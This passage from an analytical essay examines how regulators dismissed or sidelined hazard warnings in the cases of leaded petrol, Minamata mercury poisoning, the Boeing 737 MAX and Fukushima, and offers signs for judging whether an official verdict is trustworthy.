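The committee wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse", said the Surgeon General should supervise it and urged him to ask Congress for money. But it set no date for a second report and did not say how much stored lead, or in which people, would justify reconsidering the decision. Because the petrol was already back on sale, officials could keep the decision in place by doing nothing.

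The Public Health Service did propose some monitoring. Under its draft regulations, which the states were free to adopt or ignore, the distributor would have selected at least 40 men who mixed the concentrated additive into petrol. These men would have had regular medical examinations, with the results sent to the Surgeon General. Factory workers would have been examined too. The examinations would thus have covered workers whom everyone already accepted were in danger, but not drivers or children.

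The committee disbanded because it had finished its job. But according to Needleman and Gee, the Public Health Service never carried out the long-term studies, and for the next 40 years Ethyl and General Motors funded and conducted all the research on the additive. By the mid-1930s at least 70% of American petrol contained it. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition, ordered a competitor to stop criticising Ethyl petrol, which the commission described as "entirely safe" for the public. The commission omitted the earlier qualifier "at present", although nobody had done the study that might have justified dropping it.

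### Kehoe's research

Kehoe led most of the industry's research. He was Ethyl's medical director and ran a laboratory in Cincinnati that Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors had set up with an initial $130,000. At the 1925 conference he had promised that the company would withdraw the petrol if anyone demonstrated a hazard, but hardly anyone outside the industry now had the money to try.

His central claim was that people had always carried lead in their bodies. He believed that the body could cope with lead below a certain threshold, and that the public's exposure was far below it. He derived a threshold for adults of 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood from experiments in which volunteers ate or breathed measured amounts of lead for months or years. Doctors would notice symptoms at roughly that level, so the threshold could not reveal any harm they would miss.

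Kehoe's comparison groups were also flawed. In his early studies he compared men who handled the additive with others in the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead was natural and could not be doing much harm. When critics objected, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead there too. He had already seen such a comparison fail. At the 1925 conference he reported that his untreated guinea pigs contained as much lead as the treated ones because staff had stored returned cans of the additive in the same room, and he admitted that this had completely spoiled the experiment.

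### Patterson, Needleman and the phase-out

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. He had been measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, but lead from the air, water and his own hair kept contaminating his samples, so he built a much cleaner laboratory. In 1965 he published evidence that modern people carried far more lead than their ancestors, about 600 times as much by Needleman and Gee's account. Ice cores and deep-sea sediments later supported his finding.

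If Patterson was right, the Mexican farmers whom Kehoe had treated as unexposed had absorbed industrial lead, like almost everyone else alive. A typical level was therefore not necessarily natural or harmless. Patterson strongly suspected that this lead was making people ill but had not shown it. His work did show that forty years of comparisons could not have settled the question.

Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician, supplied evidence of harm in 1979. He analysed milk teeth from more than 2,000 children and found that those with more lead scored about five points lower on intelligence tests, on average. The industry called that difference small. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, if every child lost five points, the share scoring below 70 would rise from about 2.3% to 4.8%, an extra 25,000 children in every million.

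Needleman co-wrote the European Environment Agency's chapter, so it gives his side of the dispute. A correlation in one study could also have other explanations, such as poverty. But later researchers found effects at blood lead levels below 10 micrograms per decilitre, whereas doctors in the 1960s considered a child's level elevated only at 60 or above. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a 2022 systematic review, states that no level of lead is safe.

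In 1972, before Needleman's results came out, the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed limiting lead in petrol on health grounds. The industry already needed some unleaded petrol, because General Motors had announced in 1970 that it would fit catalytic converters, which lead ruins. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, a first-hand account, few published studies supported the proposal at the time, but the agency held that the law did not require irrefutable evidence of harm. The Ethyl company and others sued and won at first. By 1976 the burden of proof had moved most of the way to where Aub wanted it in 1925. An appeals court upheld the final rule that year, reasoning that regulation "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm".

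Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. By 1986 leaded petrol had almost disappeared from the US market. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The Nation (2000) estimated that about 68 million young American children were exposed to toxic levels of lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987. That is a journalist's calculation and depends on what counts as toxic, but even a much lower figure would be very large.

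### Did officials lack the tools?

The best defence of the officials of 1926 is that nobody could measure low-level harm at the time. Aub told the conference that his team had needed several months to learn how to recover all the lead from a bone sample. Large studies of children's intelligence were decades away. The critics had also made mistakes. After the Bayway deaths, Henderson told newspapers that a faulty car could cause mania along Fifth Avenue. Kovarik explains in *The Ethyl conflict & the media* that Henderson said this because he wrongly believed drivers would be using the undiluted additive. An official who remembered that mistake might reasonably have discounted his next warning.

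This defence convincingly excuses the committee for missing the particular harm that Needleman found, a five-point loss in children's test scores. There was also at least an arguable case for lifting the suspension in 1926. But the defence is a much weaker excuse for the forty years that followed.

The critics' requests in 1925 could be met with existing science. Burnham wanted the government to collect the medical records of every worker who had handled the additive, and to test people exposed to exhaust fumes for long enough to absorb the lead. Henderson wanted Congress to give a federal body legal authority to investigate such substances. Hamilton asked chemists to look for a substitute, and several were already known, including blends of petrol with alcohol. The conference accepted some of the requests, such as public funding and a second public meeting, but its deadline was too soon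 for a long study.

The committee wrote that the "exact methods now available" should make it possible to follow the effects of wider use. Its blood and stool tests had detected extra lead in garage workers after about two years. The Public Health Service could have repeated them on the same men in 1930 and 1935, and measured the dust on a busy street. Aub had found stored lead in the bones of seven of 26 amputees, and another 26 samples every few years would have given some idea of whether the public was accumulating it. If lead was building up in ordinary people, officials could have found out decades before Patterson did. The findings would not have proved that children were losing intelligence, and the industry would have disputed what they meant.

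## Seeing whether the inquiry was ended and its messengers discredited: Minamata disease

The long-term studies that should have followed the 1926 petrol report never began. In other cases officials stop research that is already producing answers, or encourage the public to distrust the researchers. An observer can detect this by recording, for each person or institution with inconvenient findings, what they found, what happened to their funding and remit over the following months, who took over the unanswered question, and how officials replied. Someone with no knowledge of the science can usually find this information in membership lists, budgets and newspapers.

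The signs "the inquiry ended" and "the messengers discredited" appeared in Minamata, a factory town in south-western Japan where industrial mercury poisoned people who ate local fish. Much of the history comes from people who took the patients' side. Masazumi Harada, who co-wrote the European Environment Agency's *Minamata disease*, began studying the patients in 1961. As a student, the engineer Jun Ui helped expose the company's secret experiments, and he later told the story in *Minamata Disease* (Ui, 1992). They were well informed but not neutral, though Japan's Supreme Court eventually agreed with them that the government should have acted much sooner.

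### From the first patients to mercury

On 1 May 1956 doctors at a hospital owned by Chisso, a chemical company, told the local health centre about several patients with an unknown brain disease. Two were young sisters who had difficulty walking and speaking. Fishermen had already seen cats convulse and die, and their annual catch had fallen from about 459 tonnes in the early 1950s to 96 tonnes. By the end of 1956 doctors had confirmed 54 human cases, 17 of them fatal, according to *Lecture on Methylmercury Poisoning in Minamata (MPM)* (Yokoyama, 2018).

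Chisso's factory used mercury to make acetaldehyde, an ingredient of plastics, and discharged the waste into Minamata Bay. The company paid about half of the town's taxes, and the mayor was a former manager of the factory.

Researchers at Kumamoto University reported on 3 November 1956 that the disease was not contagious. They thought a heavy metal, probably from the factory, had contaminated fish in the bay, and that people got the disease by eating them. In February 1957 they recommended that the prefecture, the regional government, ban fishing or invoke the Food Sanitation Act, which allowed it to prohibit the sale of poisonous food. The prefecture asked the health ministry, whose team had also traced the disease to the fish, about using the act. The ministry replied in September that the law could not apply, because there was "no clear evidence that all fish and all shellfish are poisoned".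 Officials kept advising people not to eat the fish, but many poor families had no livelihood except fishing.

The ministry was asking for too much evidence. Shizuoka, another prefecture, had used the same law against poisonous shellfish in 1950 without knowing what the poison was. As Tsuda, Yorifuji and Harada (2011) argue in *Environmental Health Research Implications of Methylmercury*, authorities can stop an outbreak once they know its source and how it reaches people, even if they have not identified the substance causing it.

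In looking for the substance responsible, the Kumamoto group first ruled out mercury, because they assumed that no factory would throw away anything so expensive, and tested manganese, thallium and selenium instead. In 1958 Douglas McAlpine, a visiting British neurologist, noticed that the patients' symptoms resembled those of methylmercury poisoning. Methylmercury is an *organic* form of mercury, meaning that the metal is bound to carbon, and it readily enters the brain. On 22 July 1959 the Kumamoto group announced that mercury was the likely cause.

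Chisso had moved its acetaldehyde waste outlet from the bay to the mouth of a river in September 1958. Hajime Hosokawa, the director of the company's hospital, objected that if people fell ill there too, this would prove the waste was responsible. From March 1959, new patients appeared along that stretch of coast.

### Cat 400

That July Hosokawa began giving factory waste to cats. Cat number 400 had received waste from the acetaldehyde plant for about eleven weeks when it developed the disease on 6 or 7 October (accounts differ). Chisso's managers stopped the experiment and kept the result secret. Hosokawa resumed the work in 1960 and got the same result, but left the company in 1962 without publishing it. He testified about cat 400 in 1970, from a hospital bed, a few months before he died.

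One sick cat would have directed the university to the right part of the factory, though it would not have proved the case. The researchers were instead studying the production of vinyl chloride, another plastics ingredient, because Chisso had mentioned only that process when they asked in 1957.

A company concealed this, so the concealment does not count as official closure. An outsider in 1960 could not have known about it, but could have seen what the government did to its own investigation.

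### The committee that disappeared

In January 1959 the health ministry set up a special Minamata committee under its Food Sanitation Investigation Council. On 12 November the council reported to the minister that organic mercury in fish and shellfish from around the bay was the main cause of the disease. Yokoyama lists seven grounds for the finding, including autopsies, the mercury in patients' organs and experiments in which cats given organic mercury developed the same symptoms.

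The report did not mention the factory. A ministry official had told the committee's representative not to name it, saying that nobody had scientifically proved the connection. Yokoyama writes that trade minister Hayato Ikeda opposed the report in cabinet and that the government dissolved the committee the next day. According to the European Environment Agency, the government never gave an official reason.

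The committee had identified the poison but not its source when it was disbanded, and the government needed to know the source to stop the poisoning. Disbanding a committee is normal when it has finished its work, but if a question is still open, it matters who takes it over and whether they have the expertise and money to answer it.

The question of what caused Minamata disease passed to a new council under the Economic Planning Agency. *An Examination of "Minamata Disease General Investigation and Research Liaison Council"* (2010) describes its eight scientists as four specialists in fisheries, two chemists and only two medical researchers. They met four times in 1960 and 1961. At the third meeting they heard that Makio Uchida of Kumamoto University had extracted organic mercury from the bay's shellfish. At the fourth, critics presented contrary results that nobody had verified. Shiro Akahori,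 Japan's leading biochemist, accepted those results and expressed doubt about the mercury theory. The council left the cause uncertain, although the earlier committee had already identified it.

The remaining official research soon stopped as well. In 1960, Kumamoto Prefecture measured mercury in the hair of 1,645 healthy fishermen. The median in Minamata was 30 parts per million, compared with 2.1 in Kumamoto city, where people had not been exposed. The investigators wanted to continue, but the prefecture ended the work in 1962 and never told the fishermen their results. The national Fisheries Agency stopped its research in March of that year, and no government body studied the disease again until 1968.

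Ui reports that the government also cut off Kumamoto University's funding. The university carried on, but under a new dean it began taking money from Chisso. Its medical school later told staff they could do laboratory experiments on the disease but no clinical research, the kind most likely to find more patients.

This is *closure by organisation*. Officials don't have to deny the hazard, because nobody responsible for investigating it is still doing so. This is harder to notice than a false reassurance because there may be no statement to check. The evidence for it is strongest when the work ends soon after an inconvenient finding and nobody competent takes it over, and weaker when a ministry is cutting all its research budgets at once.

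### Why the matter looked settled

Other explanations made the cause seem more doubtful than it was. An executive of the chemical industry's association blamed explosives that the military had dumped in the bay. Raisaku Kiyoura, a professor in Tokyo, blamed amines (compounds related to ammonia), and another Tokyo professor blamed rotten fish. Ui says that Chisso and the trade ministry had commissioned some of the scholars who produced rival theories. In April 1960 a committee of Tokyo academics under Takeo Tamiya, president of the Japanese Medical Association, began its own inquiry, funded mostly by Chisso. The committee broke up in 1962 without reaching a conclusion.

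The trade ministry had also told Chisso to move the outlet back to the bay and treat its waste. The treatment plant opened in December 1959. It neutralised acids and removed solid particles, but could not remove organic mercury. Chisso advertised "complete purification", members of the Kumamoto group believed it, and residents started eating the fish again. Regular tests would have exposed the failure, because the mercury content of the seafood did not fall.

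In the same month the prefectural governor and the mayor persuaded the patients' association to accept a settlement. Chisso would pay 300,000 yen, then about $830, for each death, and 100,000 yen a year to each surviving adult. In return the patients gave up any further claim, even if the factory was later proved responsible. Ui infers from this clause that Chisso already knew its factory was responsible. The clause alone is weak evidence of that, since a lawyer might write it for any client facing an uncertain claim, but Chisso's managers had also learned about cat 400 two months earlier. A court annulled the agreement in 1973.

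Many people now believed the disease was over, partly because official screening recognised only severe, textbook cases. The Kumamoto researchers examined residents of the affected areas and found 131 with similar neurological signs, but the screening council recognised only two. In March 1962 the researchers themselves wrote that the disease "seems to have terminated at last".

### Niigata and the official reversal

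Later in 1962 Katsuro Irukayama, a professor at Kumamoto, extracted methylmercury from the acetaldehyde plant's sludge. The university formally announced in February 1963 that methylmercury was the poison, but the government still did not regulate the factory.

According to the Ministry of the Environment, officials in Niigata, a prefecture far from Minamata, learned of a patient with suspected organic mercury poisoning on 31 May 1965. Upstream, the company Showa Denko was making acetaldehyde by the same process as Chisso. In November 1959, a trade ministry official had argued that if Chisso's process caused the disease, there would also be patients near similar factories. Niigata now had such patients, but by Ui's account the industrial ministries again promoted other theories and cut research money. The disease eventually affected more than 1,500 people in Niigata.

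The government accepted on 26 September 1968 that waste from the two companies had caused both outbreaks. By then it had little left to regulate, because Chisso had stopped using the process in May.

In December 1995 the prime minister expressed remorse for the delay but maintained that the government had made "every possible effort that could have been made at each given time", according to the National Institute for Minamata Disease's *Lest we should repeat the tragedy of Minamata disease* (1999). But on 15 October 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that the state and the prefecture had acted illegally by failing to control the factory's waste from January 1960. As Down To Earth reports in *Japanese government indicted*, the court found that the government could have recognised the cause by late 1959, and ordered it to compensate 37 victims. By the court's reckoning, then, the government had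 enough evidence to act within weeks of dissolving its committee, without anything that scientists discovered in the 1960s.

Nobody knows how many people the mercury harmed. Japan had officially recognised 2,273 patients by September 2011, but tens of thousands more had symptoms typical of methylmercury poisoning. *Survey of the Extent of the Persisting Effects of Methylmercury Pollution* estimates that about 500,000 people may have been exposed and notes that researchers have done very few comprehensive health surveys. Without early surveys, it is now hard to establish who was ill and why. In October 2026, victims from Niigata were still suing the state and Showa Denko's successor in the Tokyo High Court, according to *Swift relief for Minamata victims* (2026) in the newspaper Shimbun Akahata.

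### Telling rebuttal from discrediting

Officials and companies are entitled to dispute a warning. Their reply counts as discrediting rather than ordinary rebuttal if its only reasons to doubt the claim are about the person who made it.

Chisso's main objections in 1959 pass this test:

- The factory had used mercury since 1932, so why did so many people fall ill only from 1954?
- Many factories made acetaldehyde, so why was there disease only at Minamata?
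- The factory used inorganic mercury, so how could it have released the organic kind?

These were reasonable questions, and researchers later answered them. Chisso had changed its process in 1951, and by one estimate its methylmercury emissions rose from 4.5 to 23.3 kilograms that year. Chisso was also the largest producer, and its methods created more methylmercury per tonne than other factories' did. The last objection was dishonest or careless, because a company researcher had shown in 1951 that the process formed organic mercury. But it was still a claim about chemistry that evidence could refute.

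Chisso also argued that the Kumamoto group was hard to trust because it had previously suspected other metals. This objection concerned the researchers and didn't address the evidence on mercury. Competent investigators also rule out wrong answers as they work. The historian Timothy George, whom the European Environment Agency's chapter quotes, describes a related attack, that people could trust scientists from the "centre" over those from "hick" universities. Ikeda, the trade minister, complained that publishing the mercury theory had caused social conflict. This may have been true, since fishermen had broken into the factory in November 1959, but it had no bearing on whether mercury was poisoning people.

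*Closure by attack on motive or competence* works because most people cannot judge the evidence themselves and have to decide whom to trust. Once they think a university is second-rate, they see little need to consider its experiments. Dismissive labels for a whole group, such as those some officials use for critics of AI, can have the same effect.

A critic's funding and record are sometimes relevant, particularly when nobody else can check the data behind the claim. They are a reason to examine the work more closely, but they do not show that it is wrong. The same rule applies to people who dispute a warning. The professor who blamed rotten fish thanked Chisso in his paper, which was a good reason to check his theory, but the evidence against the theory was that people in Minamata had plenty of fresh fish. An official who mentions a critic's motives and then answers the evidence has not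 shown this sign.

Ill-treatment does not make a critic right, either. The Kumamoto researchers lost funding and put up with insults, and they were right that mercury caused the disease. But they were wrong about which process produced the mercury, and also when they suggested that the disease had ended.

Some people whose warnings are dismissed turn out to be right. In 1961 a mother in Minamata told Harada that her younger son, who had never eaten fish, was ill because he had absorbed the mercury she ate while pregnant. Harada dismissed her explanation as an amateur's guess, since doctors then believed the placenta kept poisons out. Autopsies of two children later found methylmercury poisoning from before birth, and in December 1962 officials recognised 17 children as having the disease.

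## Checking whether the judge depends on those it judges: the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima

In Minamata the government stopped research that was producing answers. But a body can also complete its investigation, follow its own rules and still miss a hazard, because nearly everything it knows comes from the company it is investigating. The fourth step in judging an official verdict is to trace this dependence by asking three questions:

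- Who supplied the evidence?
- Who employs the people who assessed it?
- What would the body lose by admitting the hazard?

The answers show how far the body fits the sign "a judge dependent on those it judges". Almost every regulator depends on industry to some extent, so the degree matters. The sign is strongest when nobody at the body could tell if the maker had left something out.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to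 Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its judgements of motive therefore call for more caution than the emails and test results it reproduces.

### How Boeing employees came to certify Boeing aircraft

Airlines cannot fly a new model until the agency has certified that the design meets its safety rules. Under *delegated certification*, the agency authorises a manufacturer's employees to do part of that work on the agency's behalf. American regulators have done this for more than 50 years, and other countries do it too, because the employees know the aircraft and regulators have few staff.

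Boeing had about 1,500 of these authorised representatives. They acted for the agency, but Boeing paid and supervised them. Under rules that took full effect in 2009, Boeing also appointed them. The agency's office for overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff. Only six of its 24 engineers were senior.

The 2009 system also put Boeing managers between the representatives and the agency's specialists. This spared the specialists many routine queries but made it harder for a worried representative to reach them. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the agency would, and that this check no longer existed.

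The Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk work to Boeing and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The tasks it first kept and later delegated included reviewing safety documents on new flight-control software.

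### What MCAS did

To compete with a new Airbus model, Boeing put larger engines on the 737, a 1960s design, instead of building a new aircraft. The engines' size and position made the aircraft less stable when its nose was already pitched steeply upwards. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

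MCAS relied on a sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two, but the software used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight, and it could do so again each time the pilots corrected it. The pilots could stop it by cutting electrical power to the stabiliser with two switches, but first they had to work out what was happening.

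Few pilots knew that MCAS existed. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let the software move the stabiliser further at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the agency for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with the request to the agency.

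The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had told the agency's flight-test staff about the changes but not its certification engineers, Courthouse News reported. Boeing's silence was therefore only part of the problem, since the agency's offices had also failed to share information with each other.

### What Boeing kept to itself

Boeing's representatives knew several things that would have helped the agency judge MCAS.

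| Year | What Boeing knew | What happened to the information |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and called the result "catastrophic" | At least four representatives knew, but there is no evidence that anyone told the agency |
| 2013 | Presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training | Staff planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a representative agreed |
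| 2016 | A representative worried about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | Colleagues discounted the concern, and the representative did not tell the agency |
| 2017 | A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet | A representative accepted a plan to fix it in 2020, and Boeing told the agency only after the first crash |

The simulator result mattered most, because the agency's guidance assumed that pilots would react to this kind of fault within four seconds. Boeing also had a financial reason to play down the need for training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the agency required simulator training, and Southwest had ordered 200.

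Boeing disputes part of this account. Its lawyer told the committee that the 2013 discussion had ended with a decision to keep using the name MCAS. No rule required the company to share the simulator result, so an honest regulator dealing with a company that obeyed the rules could still have certified the aircraft without seeing the most worrying test.

Some of the evidence that Boeing did offer regulators was weak. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), Boeing argued that a similar system had performed well on a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in important ways.

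### The estimate of 15 crashes

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS more than 20 times. On 7 November the agency issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots what to do if the stabiliser moved by itself but did not mention MCAS. The agency had already decided that the permanent fix would be to redesign the software.

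Its analysts then estimated how dangerous the aircraft would be without a redesign. FlightGlobal dates their analysis to 3 December. They predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet, even with the directive in force. They had assumed that:

- the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft;
- it would fly for 30 years, according to the House committee, or 45 years, according to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*;
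- only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a false activation;
- each crash would kill everyone on board and a few people on the ground.

The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, which officials expected to be ready by July 2019. This decision was less reckless than the figure of 15 suggests, because that figure covers decades of flying by a fleet many times larger than the one then in service.

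By a rough calculation, the chance of a second crash before the fix would be about 1 in 40. If 4,800 aircraft fly for 30 years, they accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15 crashes amount to one every 9,600 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for the seven months until July would accumulate some 230 aircraft-years. If the 15 crashes were spread over 45 years instead, the chance would be about 1 in 60. Both estimates slightly understate the risk, because the fleet would take years to reach its full size, so the 15 crashes would be spread over fewer aircraft-years.

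A 1 in 40 chance of killing nearly 200 people is high for a modern airliner, but an official could at least debate whether it was acceptable. That estimate depends on the assumption about how often pilots would respond correctly. If one pilot in ten failed to, the expected number of crashes would be ten times higher, and the chance of a crash before July would be about 1 in 5.

The agency had reasons to doubt the assumption. By December two crews had faced the fault, on consecutive flights of the same Lion Air aircraft. The first crew recovered, but only after a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told them which switches to use. The second crew crashed. The directive should have improved later crews' odds of recovering, though probably not to 99 in 100. Boeing's simulator test was the best evidence of how quickly a pilot would react, and Boeing had not shared it.

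The second crash also suggests that the assumption about pilots was the main error. Under the 30-year version of the analysis, there would be one false activation about every 96 aircraft-years. The fleet flew roughly 110 aircraft-years between the two crashes, so about one false activation would be expected. On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, a false activation led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

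### Who knew, and when the agency acted

It is still unclear which senior officials saw the estimate. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the estimate's details. At a briefing for the committee's leaders in February 2019, he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off". This was far more reassuring than the agency's analysts' prediction two months earlier, so the case also shows the sign "reassurance beyond the advice".

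Boeing was also still reassuring the agency. On 30 January it wrote that the differences MCAS made did not affect "pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety", and proposed training that consisted only of reading. The agency agreed on 1 March to evaluate the proposal, though the official in charge doubted that reading would be enough.

Within two days of the second crash, China, Britain, France, Germany, Australia and several other countries grounded the aircraft. On the evening of 12 March the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said its review of the data provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The next morning Boeing showed Bahrami that the two flights had followed similar paths. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage indicating that the wing flaps were retracted, as they must be for MCAS to activate. Bahrami recommended a grounding, and the FAA ordered it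 that afternoon.

The other countries had no better data than the FAA, but they grounded the aircraft because two new ones had crashed in similar circumstances, and waited for evidence that it was safe. The FAA wanted evidence of danger before it would act, which is the burden of proof that the makers of leaded petrol had asked for in 1925. Boeing then supplied much of that evidence, so the agency depended on the manufacturer even for the decision to ground the aircraft.

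### The agency's defence

Stephen Dickson, who took over the agency later in 2019, told the committee that the agency was a "data-driven organization" and had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it made its estimate. The full investigation did take a year, but the second claim is weak because Dickson later wrote to the committee that the agency had known after the crash that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS.

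The agency's record is a better defence. American airlines had one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights between 2010 and 2018. *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (Polek, 2019) reports that a speaker at a December 2019 hearing credited this record to decades of work on data systems and decision-making tools. Officials who had used these methods successfully for years had some reason to trust them. But the record came mostly from older aircraft, so officials could not use it to predict how pilots would react to software that those aircraft did not have.

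The agency also maintained that Boeing had complied with the rules, and its draft review of MCAS in February 2019 found no violations. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*, two senior Republicans on the committee, Sam Graves and Garret Graves, likewise said that the agency had followed its certification process, but that it had to re-evaluate its assumptions. If they are right, some of the blame shifts from individual officials to the process.

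Congress later ordered an outside review of how the agency estimates crash risk. In 2022, a National Academies of Sciences panel found that the method needed a substantial overhaul. The agency refused to discuss the December 2018 estimate with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

### Capture, pressure and dependence

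The House committee blamed the crashes partly on *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator repeatedly puts the interests of the industry it oversees ahead of the public's. The term covers several different problems, and each needs its own evidence.

The committee found signs of *pressure*, where people see a problem but fear the consequences of acting on it. It did not accuse officials of *bribery*, the most obvious form of capture. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure". The committee also found that the agency's managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for example about lightning protection on another aircraft. In the agency's certification service, 56% of those who answered a later survey thought that outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff who received that survey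 replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so.

*Dependence on a firm's knowledge* can arise without corruption or fear. A certification engineer could have been honest, brave and hostile to Boeing, and still not have known about a simulator test that nobody had mentioned. Unlike punishing bribery or protecting whistleblowers, requiring Boeing to disclose bad test results would have helped that engineer.

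Officials' careers are weaker evidence. Bahrami worked from 2013 to 2017 for a trade association that represents Boeing, then returned to the agency as its head of safety. Such a career may lead someone to see problems as the industry does, which is a good reason to look closely at that person's decisions. But Bahrami was away from the agency for most of the certification and had no part in approving the aircraft. Dismissing an official's verdict only because of a former job is the same mistake as dismissing a critic's warning because of who pays the critic.

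### Fukushima

Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The ministry's energy policy relied on building and running reactors. Admitting that a plant was unsafe would have undermined that policy and cast doubt on licences the government had already granted.

In July 2002 a government earthquake research body judged that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 could cause a large tsunami anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. It put the chance of this happening somewhere in the area within 30 years at about 20%. The regulator asked the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, to calculate the effect there. According to evidence from later lawsuits, TEPCO's staff resisted for about 40 minutes and the regulator gave way.

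TEPCO had the calculation done in 2008, and the result was a wave of up to 15.7 metres. The main reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above the sea, and the plant's defences assumed a wave of about 6 metres. Executives asked a professional society of civil engineers to study the method further and built no new defences in the meantime. TEPCO gave the regulator the figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami roughly that high flooded the plant and cut off its power. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

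Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician. Its 2012 report concluded that the power companies had captured their regulators. It found that the regulators had less expertise than the companies and were reluctant to write new rules because they had already committed to the idea that the plants were safe. It also found that the regulator and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. So the regulator lacked expertise, but it also failed to act on a danger it knew about.

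Japanese courts have disagreed about whether anyone should have foreseen the disaster. Three of the first four high-court rulings on evacuees' claims held the state liable. In June 2022 the Supreme Court overruled them by three votes to one. It found that a sea wall based on the predicted tsunami would probably not have stopped the real one, which was much larger overall and came from a different direction. The dissenting judge thought the regulator could also have required the company to waterproof the buildings. Courts acquitted former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence, and the verdict became final in 2025. Shareholders won damages of about 13 trillion yen from four former executives in 2022, but an appeal court reversed that decision in 2025.

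The main dispute in the cases against the executives was whether the 2002 assessment was reliable enough to oblige them to act. The research body itself later graded its confidence in parts of the assessment as fairly low. But a warning can be too uncertain to justify shutting a plant and still be specific enough to investigate. In 2002 the regulator dropped the question too soon by letting the company decide whether to do a calculation that could have shown the plant to be unsafe.

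### "Only the industry has the expertise"

Defenders of delegation reply that regulators have no real alternative. An aircraft's designers understand it best, and a government would need to hire thousands of engineers to repeat all their work. Those engineers would also know less at first. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the expertise needed to assess the most capable AI systems similarly accumulates in the companies that build them.

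Companies will have to produce most of the evidence, as the reply says, but that does not mean they should also choose which evidence the regulator sees or appoint the people who judge it. Expertise is also seldom as exclusive to the industry as the reply assumes. The scientists who warned about tsunamis off Fukushima worked for the government or advised it, and knew more about earthquakes than TEPCO did. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes independently of both the FAA and the manufacturers.

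Checking an answer also takes less expertise than producing it. The FAA did not need to know how to design an airliner to question the assumption that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly. It could have asked Boeing for the results of every simulator session in which MCAS had activated by mistake, then timed some ordinary airline pilots in a simulator.

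## Allowing for false alarms and hindsight

The strongest objection to the six signs is that they come from famous failures. People remember BSE, leaded petrol and Minamata because the warnings proved right. Officials have also dismissed many warnings that proved wrong, but hardly anyone holds an inquiry into a correct dismissal or publishes the memos behind it. If officials drop caveats, cut research and insult critics just as often when the warning is wrong, the signs only describe how governments usually respond to warnings.

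This problem is called *selection on the outcome*, which means choosing cases by how they ended, then treating whatever they have in common as a clue. Someone who studied only fatal car crashes would find that nearly every driver wore shoes. To learn whether shoes matter, they would also need to study drivers who arrived safely. Similarly, a sign is informative only if it appears more often when officials wrongly dismiss a warning than when they rightly dismiss one.

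### Hindsight bias

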